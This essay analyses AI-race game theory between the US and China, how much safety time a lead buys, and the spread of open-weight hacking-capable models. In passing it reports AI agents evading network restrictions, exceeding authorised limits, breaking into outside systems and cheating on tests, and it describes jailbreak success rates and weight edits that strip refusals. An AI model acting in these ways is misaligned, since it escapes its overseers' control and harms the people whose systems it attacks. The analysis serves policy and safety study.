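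As long as America is ahead, the only enmity in the formula is China's, meaning how much China dreads an American victory. American hostility does harm only by adding to that dread. A credible promise that China would keep its independence and share in the benefits could therefore make America's own AI safer. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity through joint projects, shared discoveries and common aims.

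The formula also gives some support to the case for a larger lead. Even the most hostile laggard cannot take fewer than zero precautions, so the leader can always maintain a safety level equal to its lead without falling behind. If China's enmity is already 0.8, raising it to the maximum would lower the leader's safety only from 0.25 to 0.2, while doubling the lead would raise safety to at least 0.4. Widening the lead is therefore most likely to reduce safety when relations are fairly good, because enmity then has more room to rise.

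### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens if more teams join, or if teams know less about each other. They assume each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum. The higher the maximum, the more capability decides the race and the less a team can gain by cutting corners. The table shows what their formulas give for two examples. In the first, the maximum is 2 and enmity is 1. In the second, both are 0.5.

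| What each team knows | Skill matters more: 2 teams | Skill matters more: 5 teams | Cutting corners matters more: 2 teams | Cutting corners matters more: 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 78% | 86% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

More teams usually raise the chance of disaster because they narrow the gap between the best team and the second best. If teams know each other's capabilities, going from two teams to five halves that gap on average. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

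Information can be harmful because it lets teams work out when cutting corners would help them win. Teams that discover they are nearly level know that slightly less safety would change the result, whereas a team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, cannot tell. However, Armstrong and colleagues overstate this in their summary when they say that danger increases the more teams know about each other. The right-hand half of the table shows that knowing a rival's capability can also make the race safer, which they acknowledge later in the paper.

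In the original model, the country with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let luck affect who wins. They call a race decisive if a small advantage in performance greatly improves a country's chance of winning. Countries are careful when a race is not decisive, because sacrificing safety barely improves their chance of winning, but in a highly decisive race even a tiny advantage is worth a large risk.

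Decisiveness also determines whether openness makes a race safer. Countries that can see each other's capabilities may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or learn that they are close and cut back sharply on safety. The second effect outweighs the first only in highly decisive races. In other races, openness is safer than secrecy because a country that does not know where its rival stands may cut corners for fear of being behind.

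Their best-known example of this fear is the missile race of the late 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. America responded with a rapid build-up. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The case illustrates how a false belief can drive a race, although America kept building after it learned the truth and had built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. It is also weak evidence about safety, because building more missiles is different from taking fewer precautions with them.

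Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb to show the effect of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work. Secrecy and spending increased, and the United States tested the bomb even though some of its scientists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This fits the theory, but America had also entered the war by 1942, so fear of a German bomb could explain much of the change.

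Beliefs about the US–China race could have similar effects. If America's lead is 0.2 but its developers think it is 0.05, they will aim for a safety level of about 0.06 when their actual lead would allow 0.25. Claims that China is "nanoseconds behind" would therefore be dangerous if they were false and developers believed them. Exaggerated claims that the next breakthrough will decide everything would be dangerous too. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that hype about language models could have this effect, citing experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Their example now looks weaker, but a government that overestimates how decisive a race is will still take risks for little gain.

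### When the laggard gambles

In the original model with full information, the laggard threatens to build the dangerous system but never does, and the leader wins. In the working draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) consider a race in which the laggard may actually try to build it.

In one model, two countries race to develop a technology and learn about it over time. In each round, a country can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. Using the more powerful version improves a country's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt its rival too. A country that keeps waiting may eventually learn to use the technology safely, but its rival may win first.

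A simplified, single-round version shows why a laggard might gamble. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits, an outcome worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. If it uses its best technology now, it has a 10% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and an 80% chance of losing. Gambling is then worth 0.1 + 0.8(1 − *e*), which is better than waiting if enmity is above 0.5. If the chance of winning is 30% and the risk of disaster is still 10%, the laggard will gamble at any enmity above 0.25. If the chance of winning is only 1%, enmity has to exceed about 0.91. A laggard is therefore most likely to gamble when its enmity is high and recklessness gives it a reasonable chance of winning.

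If this laggard catches up, it may become more careful, because it can then get the same performance from a version it understands better and has a fair chance of winning without gambling. Stafford and colleagues therefore find that a tie can be safer than a race with a clear leader when enmity is high and the laggard is capable. When enmity is moderate or the laggard has little chance of winning, a race with a clear leader can be safer, because the laggard prefers to wait.

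In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, a tie is always the worst case because a lead of zero gives a safety level of zero. The models differ on this mainly because Stafford and colleagues let countries wait and learn, which gives a country that is level with its rival something to lose by rushing.

The effect of widening America's lead could therefore depend on how far behind China already is. A slightly larger lead might turn a nearly level China from a cautious competitor into a desperate one, while a much larger lead might leave an already desperate China with so little chance of winning that it stopped trying. The model gives no estimate, in months, of the lead needed for either change, and nobody has measured China's willingness to gamble. Stafford and colleagues caution against trying to adjust the gap between great powers. They think it may be better to reduce enmity, because more enmity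 never makes the race safer in their model.

Some experimental evidence suggests that falling behind encourages risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a game in which unsafe development was faster. Players chose it more often when they were behind, and they also responded to whether their opponent had been safe in earlier rounds. The experiment shows that the incentive affects people, but it doesn't establish that Beijing would act the same way, because a government has advisers, domestic critics and far more at stake.

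States have also accepted risky automation to avoid a worse position. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating nuclear launch decisions, and suggest that weaker states that are losing ground may be tempted to hand such decisions to AI. Such a state could increase the danger without building a frontier model, because it could give launch decisions to an ordinary one.

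Stafford and colleagues' model also implies that safety research can increase the total risk. In one example with low enmity (0.3), both countries hold off on using the most powerful version of the technology until they understand it better if each use has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If the chance is below about 17%, both use it as soon as they can. Research that lowered the chance from 21% to 16% could therefore make both countries willing to use a technology they had been afraid to use. This is less of a concern when enmity is high, because hostile rivals may use the powerful version anyway, in which case making it safer reduces the total risk.

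### A race with no finish line

Unlike these models, the one in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has no point at which somebody wins. Its players are two companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does. Knowledge about safety advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the most capable AI gets ahead of that knowledge.

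Two companies can keep racing even if the race has no finish line. If the danger is low enough, neither can be relied on to hold back for long. If it is high enough, racing forever is no longer stable. At levels of danger in between, the companies could settle into either racing or restraint. Graylin and Anthropic agree that there is no finish line, but that is not enough to make a race safe.

A lead has a different effect in this model. Only the most capable AI creates danger, so a laggard can hurry to catch up without adding any, and the leader may do best to pause and let it. Hostility can make restraint easier to sustain, because two companies gain less from racing together if each one's progress mostly cancels out the other's. Secrecy is harmful because a company that can hide its progress can build a lead before its rival responds. The earlier warnings about enmity and openness therefore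 apply most clearly to a race that one competitor can win outright.

### When safety also helps performance

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every precaution puts a developer at a disadvantage in the race. In practice, some safety work makes a system more useful. Customers and armies want AI that follows instructions, and a company that cannot control its model may struggle to sell it.

If each unit of safety reduces performance by only a fraction *t* of a unit, the laggard has to cut its safety by more than *d*/*t* to overtake, and the leader's safety becomes *d*/(*te*). With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, lowering *t* from 1 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety from 0.25 to 0.5, as much as doubling its lead would. If precautions don't reduce performance at all, both sides take all of them. Whenever they do reduce it, a leader would still benefit from a larger lead and a less hostile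 rival.

Making safety easier to achieve therefore looks better than widening the lead, because it need not make the rival more hostile. But the benefit depends on which kind of safety becomes easier. Developers will make models reliable in ordinary use anyway, whereas a race threatens precautions with no immediate commercial value, such as delaying a release to look for rare but catastrophic failures. Work that only makes a model seem safe enough to use could also cause the problem that Stafford and colleagues describe.

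### When the risk is not shared equally

A disaster that would hit everyone gives both sides a reason to be careful, but this reason can disappear if each thinks the other will go ahead regardless. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that countries may then race however large the disaster would be. Suppose a rival will certainly build the system, and there is a 20% chance of disaster whoever builds it. A country faces that 20% whether it races or not, so its decision depends only on the prize and not on the size of the disaster.

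This holds only if racing adds nothing to the danger. If it adds anything, a bad enough disaster would outweigh any benefit of winning. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find that both countries can prefer to pause if they fear a loss of control enough. Warning officials about the scale of a catastrophe may therefore do little to persuade them to hold back unless they also believe their own restraint would make one less likely.

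Other models, such as the one in *To regulate or not* (2019), assume that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. That fits a military system that kills its own operators, but not an AI that escapes human control altogether. Stafford and colleagues find that their main results still hold under this assumption. A desperate laggard still gambles, and modest safety improvements can still backfire. The main difference is that the leader no longer has a reason to rush to stop the laggard from causing a disaster first.

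A country could lose control of an AI during testing even if it loses the race, so the loser's mistakes may matter as well as the winner's. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this makes every country less careful, since each bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. In the simplest version of their model, with an enmity of 0.9, countries can choose up to 45% less safety if the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's. This weakens the case for relying on a careful leader, because the leader's caution does not prevent an accident in its rival's laboratory.

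Countries may also disagree about how bad a disaster would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies care more about avoiding one, by analogy with their greater concern about military casualties. A democracy racing against a less careful autocracy then reduces its own safety in response. The analogy is speculative, and the US government has recently favored speed over precautions. But the result does not depend on which country is a democracy, because if either side cares less about avoiding a disaster, the other has a reason to become less careful too.

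### When countries are not single actors

Competing companies run most of the race, so it is inaccurate to treat each country as one team. This assumption matters more for American policy than any other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2026) shows that splitting an industry's resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed.

When the leader has several rivals, its safety is limited by whichever would undercut it first. Suppose an American company is 0.2 ahead of its best Chinese rival, whose enmity is 0.8, and 0.05 ahead of another American company, whose enmity is 0.2. Either rival would undercut the leader if the leader's safety rose above 0.25. If export controls doubled its lead over the Chinese company to 0.4, its safety would stay at 0.25, because the other American company would still be just as close.

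The race may be better described as one among companies than between two countries, since American companies are often much closer in capability to each other than to their Chinese competitors. In that case, a larger lead over China would make American AI safer only if the leading American companies also stopped racing each other.

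## Whether a lead is spent on safety

The usual argument for a larger American lead over China is that it would lower the risk of a loss of control by giving the US more time for caution. A country that is a year ahead can spend part of that year finding and fixing faults in its AI and still finish first, but a lead of a week is too short for that.

The leader can use its lead for safety work only if the lead is real and the people in charge know roughly how large it is. The lead also has to survive theft and copying, and last longer than the safety work takes. Even then, the leader has to choose to use it this way.

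### What advocates want a lead for

Anthropic made part of this argument in its May 2026 paper, which calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic expects neck-and-neck competition to push companies in both countries to release models sooner and test them less, and to make governments reluctant to regulate. In its preferred scenario, a big advance that American companies release in 2028 has no Chinese equivalent until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies time to set rules for AI.

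However, the paper's three groups of recommendations cover access to chips, distillation and exports of American AI, and none includes a slowdown by American developers. In the paper's preferred future, the American lead is also still growing in 2028, whereas a country that used its lead to slow down for safety would normally see it shrink. The lead could still grow during a slowdown if export controls widened the gap faster than caution narrowed it. But Anthropic would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors whether or not anyone used the extra time for safety.

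Its chief executive went further in the autumn, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He thinks democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. He therefore wants limits on China's access to chips and better protection against theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

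A few months earlier, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had described military uses for a lead. A country with the equivalent of 100 million geniuses in a data centre could assign 10 million to military strategy and another 10 million to making drones. He wrote that a country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. A government that wants a lead for military advantage will be reluctant to let it shrink. China would also have reason to fear a two-year American lead, and the earlier result on enmity suggests this fear could cancel some of the lead's safety benefit.

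The Institute for Progress (IFP) makes a more direct case for using a lead to improve safety. It wants the government to set thresholds in advance for which kinds of automated AI research would be too dangerous. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move computing power and staff into safety research or into serving customers. IFP argues that a larger lead would make this shift easier to justify.

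IFP puts the current US lead at about eight months. It cites an industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven months, and thinks tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment would add several more. In the best case, the total would pass two years, but the chip controls would have to add about nine months to the 15 from the first two figures.

That is possible on IFP's own estimates. If a 16-to-1 advantage in compute (four doublings) gives a lead of about 13 months, each doubling adds a little over three months. IFP thinks the controls could raise America's advantage from about 10-to-1 to well over 100-to-1. At about three months per doubling, a tenfold increase would add about 11 months to the lead. But this estimate assumes that every policy succeeds and no state steals a model's weights.

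A lead can be useful even if nobody slows down, because it gives defenders time to prepare. Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, is very good at finding security flaws. IFP expected Chinese organisations to be able to use an equally capable model by the end of 2026, and estimated that this left America about four months to strengthen its defences. Stronger defences help against hackers and escaped AI agents, but they do not make the leader's next model easier to control.

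### How much time a lead buys

Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead. It loses four months through copying and keeps three in reserve, in case China is closer than it looks. That leaves five months for safety work. The table compares this with other made-up cases and with today's measured lead of six to nine months, which already reflects the copying so far.

| Lead | Lost through copying | Kept in reserve | Left for safety work |
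|---|---|---|---|
| 6–9 months (today) | already counted | 3 months | 3–6 months |
| 12 months | 4 months | 3 months | 5 months |
| 24 months | 4 months | 3 months | 17 months |
| 24 months | 8 months | 3 months | 13 months |

The right size for the reserve depends on how well America can measure its lead. Epoch AI's estimates of that lead since 2023 range from four to 14 months. If the government set aside three months, it would have one month left to spend under the lowest estimate and 11 under the highest.

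In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that several people in Washington said America needed a larger lead before it could slow down comfortably, but none could say clearly how large. Qian thinks they also count Chinese strengths that would matter little during a slowdown, such as abundant electricity. If people keep finding new Chinese advantages to worry about, "get ahead first" could become a permanent objection to slowing down. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, similarly asks which capabilities America has to lead in, by how much and for how long.

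A government that wants to stay ahead also has a more rational reason to keep putting off a slowdown. Once AI speeds up research, each month of lead will be worth more, just when the systems are becoming more dangerous.

The table may understate how much time America could gain, because it treats China's speed as fixed. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and fewer new algorithms to steal. It puts America's lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if America halted.

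On those figures, each month of a halt would shorten the lead by between a third and two-thirds of a month on average, so the five months in the first example would allow a halt of between seven and a half and 15 months. The true figure is probably lower, because Chinese companies could go on copying existing American models after a halt began, and would slow down most as they drew level. The first months of a halt would therefore shorten the lead faster than the later ones, and a government that wanted to keep three months in reserve would have to end the halt before it got the full benefit of the Chinese slowdown.

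America could also slow down without halting. ChinaTalk points out that each step up in ability takes several times more compute than the last, so companies could give up a large share of their compute with relatively little delay. On IFP's scale, giving up half would delay them by about three months. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute would use up a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it.

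It is more optimistic about delaying releases. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to copy it, and the gap might hardly change. But delaying releases does not slow development much, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. It also does little to prevent accidents inside the company. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on unreleased models.

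Slowing down now might give America a larger lead later. AI Futures Project notes that if American companies race ahead with poor security, China could steal a superhuman model soon after they build it. If they go slowly while they improve their security, they may build the model later, but one that China cannot steal.

### How long the safety work takes

Amodei wrote that if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of ability, safety researchers could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time, unlike today's, could not deceive people or act on their own well enough to be worth studying for these problems.

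If America loses four months of its lead to copying and keeps three in reserve, it would need a 19-month lead to spend one year on safety and a 31-month lead to spend two. Anthropic's goal of a 12- to 24-month lead might therefore allow one year of safety work but not two. A smaller lead might be enough if a US slowdown also slows China.

Lifland (2026), a researcher at AI Futures Project, thinks both figures are far too low in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping with the research. No plausible American lead would be that long. Lifland therefore wants America to pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China.

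The whole argument depends on which figure is right, and there is little evidence to settle that. Both figures are judgments, because nobody has made a superintelligence safe. Amodei runs a company that would have to stop work if the longer estimate were right, and AI Futures Project was already campaigning for a slowdown before Lifland wrote.

In an example from AI Futures Project, an AI that can do all of a company's programming would normally take 18 months to lead to one that outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything. If companies went at full speed, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover would be 75%. If America slowed down as much as it could while staying ahead of China, it would fall to about 40%. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how a lead could greatly reduce the danger and still leave it unacceptably high. They work out at a risk of about 1% a month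 for each of three companies. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

How much a lead achieves also depends on what companies do with the extra time. One of AI Futures Project's proposals would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for building better AI. They would have to publish the safety research, so that a company that passed off other work as safety research would have to share that work with its competitors. Another proposal would bar companies from using models less than about nine months old for AI research.

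AI Futures Project expects a month of delay to be most useful late in an intelligence explosion, when the danger is greatest and AI systems can help with safety research. A fixed cap on compute would provide much of its delay before then. But waiting until then to slow down is also risky, because the government might lose interest or notice the dangerous stage only after it had passed.

### What companies did in 2026

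In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models improve, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Pausing therefore depends on having a lead, but the policy doesn't guarantee that Anthropic would use a lead for safety.

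Companies nevertheless paused several times later in the year. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. In September it paused further work on its most capable models after an agent got around its network restrictions. According to The Wall Street Journal, it then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Some of Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and the company said in August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

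These pauses show that companies can hold back even with rivals close behind. They are weaker evidence that companies will use a lead to work on safety, because they came after embarrassing failures, and another incident could have driven away either company's customers or brought in regulators. The pauses were also short compared with the year or two that Amodei has in mind.

Anthropic's next delay is a better test, because Amodei says that no incident prompted it. In November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to safety projects and similar work.

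*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial". He said American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so six weeks would be between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. But Lifland's model suggests that the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

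The two figures differ so much because Anthropic kept doing other research. Pretraining also uses much less of a company's compute than it once did. Qian cites a projection from the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining's share of compute at OpenAI and Anthropic combined would fall from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026. Moving 100 people may do more for safety than the delay itself, but Lifland's estimate does not cover that effect.

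A less prominent promise, to wait before using a much better model to improve later ones, could have a larger effect. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic will try 14. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if kept up throughout an intelligence explosion, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of research by about two months and of office work by three and a half to five months. Even the longer wait would therefore use only part of America's current lead.

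In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a leading company can raise standards across the industry, because others copy practices that attract staff and customers. He says Anthropic has at times given up large parts of its commercial lead for its mission, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages others to race in this way while setting safety standards that are still far too low. If so, a company may add to the danger while building its lead, and its later safety work must first offset that.

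### Safety testing in Chinese laboratories

The argument for an American lead also assumes that Chinese developers would be less careful in the same position. Anthropic reports that, as of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results, and none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) risks. The US testing centre CAISI found that one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic also reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused dangerous requests about CBRN weapons far less often than leading American models did.

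The contrast is large, but it mostly concerns misuse. Whether a model would help a terrorist does not show whether it could escape its developer's control. Laboratories may also run tests they do not publish. A competitor of the Chinese companies chose which findings to present, although one of the findings comes from the US government.

The figures do not show how Chinese companies would behave if they were ahead. They may do little safety testing because they are trying to catch up, in which case a larger American lead could make them more careless. Or they may care less about safety in general, in which case a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Either way, the record gives America a reason to keep a lead during a slowdown. It does not show that American companies would use a larger lead to improve safety.

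### Which rival makes companies hurry

When discussing the six-week delay, Amodei also said that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This supports the earlier point that a leading company's closest rival is usually another American one. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto takes the view that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that China is too far behind to threaten America's position if the two companies slow down.

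No single company can use America's lead over China to gain time for safety work. If Anthropic stops for two months and OpenAI continues, Anthropic falls two months further behind OpenAI, but America stays about as far ahead of China. The leading American companies would have to slow down together, by agreement or because the law required it. Amodei has proposed both, though he says some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

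Rivalry with China affects American AI companies mostly through the US government, which hesitates to restrain them for fear of falling behind. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown with his slogan about winning AI. Amodei himself opposes a complete stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Most of the day-to-day pressure on a leading company therefore comes from American competitors, but rivalry with China makes it harder for the government to relieve it.

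America already has a lead of several months, but its government has not yet required companies to use any of it to develop AI more slowly. According to IFP, the closest it has come was restricting the deployment of the AI model Mythos because of its hacking abilities. That shows the government will accept some commercial cost for safety, but the restriction applied to an existing model and did not slow work on the next one.

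## How a race spreads advanced models

Advanced AI can spread through publication, copying, theft, independent development, unauthorised use of hosted models, and chips that a company buys, rents or smuggles. Publication spreads a model furthest, because everyone can get the weights at once and nobody can take them back. Competition with America has given Chinese companies good reasons to publish, but by late 2026 it was also giving them and their government reasons to stop.

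### Why companies that are behind publish

The company with the best model can charge a high price for access, while one with a slightly worse model has to attract customers in other ways, such as charging less or letting them run and alter the model privately. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic facing this kind of competition from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (called Z.ai outside China). The savings can be large. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

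Zhipu promoted GLM-5.3 partly on its openness when it announced the model in August 2026. Anthropic offered its Mythos models only to vetted organisations. Zhipu argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too, according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*.

A race also rewards speed over security. Zhipu delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking ability, but only by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Even so, a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported.

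*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques all failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the researchers also altered the weights to weaken the model's refusals, and that it could still do most of its normal tasks. A longer delay might not have helped much. AISI notes that people with the weights can often easily undo a model's training to refuse, and that a developer cannot monitor or ban users who run their own copies.

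### How far behind open models are

The lag between closed and open models limits how much time defenders have to fix flaws before anyone can download a model that can exploit them. The table lists the main estimates of this lag.

| Published | What was compared | Lag of open models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | general ability | about 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | general ability, models since January | 4 months | Epoch AI |
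| July 2026 | hacking, open models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months | AISI |
| July 2026 | hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months | AISI |
| September 2026 | reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| September 2026 | open-weight models in general | 3–6 months | Mozilla, as given by Tom's Hardware |
| October 2026 | hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

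Most of Epoch AI's figures come from its *Open-weight models*, a dated list of findings. The estimates come from different tests, so they don't form a trend. AISI's two figures are the most comparable, and they suggest open models were catching up at hacking between 2025 and mid-2026.

On AISI's 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. AISI also tested the models on longer attacks against simulated company networks. In the one attack it describes in detail, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older, but V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had never been at the frontier. The headline figure of four to seven months therefore understates V4-Pro's lag, although AISI thinks its methods slightly underestimate open models and gives the longer attacks less weight.

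### Did April's hacking abilities spread on schedule?

In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Fasano and colleagues describe Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits, or code that uses a flaw to break into a system, entirely on its own. If open models kept trailing closed ones by four to seven months, they would match these two between August and November. AISI warned against assuming that the lag would hold, because the models it had compared predated the jump.

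By one measure, they arrived at the early end of that range. Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights in August, and in Anthropic's tests the model built working exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues concluded that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but CAISI found GLM-5.3 more capable at hacking than any other open-weight model.

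GLM-5.3 was further behind in other tests. Epoch AI combined several hacking benchmarks and found that it was level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counted back from August, that is January or February, before Mythos Preview. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that it completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open model. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that leading closed models had completed nine of ten and 12 of 12 in separate tests.

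Results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 were similar. UK AISI and CAISI found that it completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. So the ability to write exploits seems to have spread as fast as expected, but the ability to carry out long attacks reliably was probably spreading more slowly than expected.

Exploit writing is dangerous on its own. According to Kumari, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two publicly known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a working exploit for $20.40. This took eight hours of computer time and 20 minutes of human attention. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

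Early access to Mythos Preview gives defenders less of a head start than it seems to. Defenders with access had found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, but finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix. With open-source software, publishing the fix can also show attackers where the flaw is.

### When rivalry closes models

As Chinese models have become more dangerous, companies and officials have become more reluctant to share them. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed banning the export of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft could also restrict the overseas use of "world-leading" language models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba then released its newest flagship Qwen model without its weights, while Tencent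 and Moonshot reduced their models' hacking abilities. An export ban on models that anyone can download is close to a ban on publishing them, because a company can't easily put weights online for Chinese users alone.

The proposal does not settle what China will do. In a July speech, President Xi called for open-source AI but also for "security and controllability". Webster concluded that Beijing wanted both and had not decided how to balance them. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) had already reported analysts' warnings that tighter rules might come soon.

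Besides government pressure, companies had commercial reasons to close their models. Anthropic observed in May, months before the proposal, that Chinese laboratories seemed to be withholding their best models and that investors were worried about how open models would make money. A company that catches up with its competitors has a more valuable product to sell, so it has less reason to give it away.

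Charles Li, an analyst at the security firm TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees AI's hacking abilities as strategic assets. If he is right, the race could spread models most while China is close enough to the United States to build dangerous ones but too far behind to want to guard them. American efforts to keep China behind might then prolong the period in which Chinese companies publish their models, though those models would be weaker.

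America has little power over weights that a Chinese company has already put online. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the danger, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

### Copying American models

A Chinese laboratory can spread a closed American model's abilities by distilling them into a model of its own and publishing it. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of "large-scale distillation attacks" and says that these attacks, the laboratories' talent and loopholes in chip controls have kept them close to American ones. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware.

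The accusations are hard to check from outside. In June, the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Zhipu did not respond when Axios asked about this (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). Similar answers alone would not prove copying, because two models can give them for other reasons, such as training on the same public text.

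A race gives the side that is behind more reason to distil the leader's models, and the leader more reason to prevent it. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October, and American companies now hide much of their models' step-by-step reasoning, because it is especially useful for training a copy. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the hidden reasoning has become a problem for DeepSeek. Hiding it may also reduce safety, though. Irregular advises organisations that use AI agents to monitor the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, and customers can't monitor reasoning that the developer hides.

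### Theft and unauthorised access

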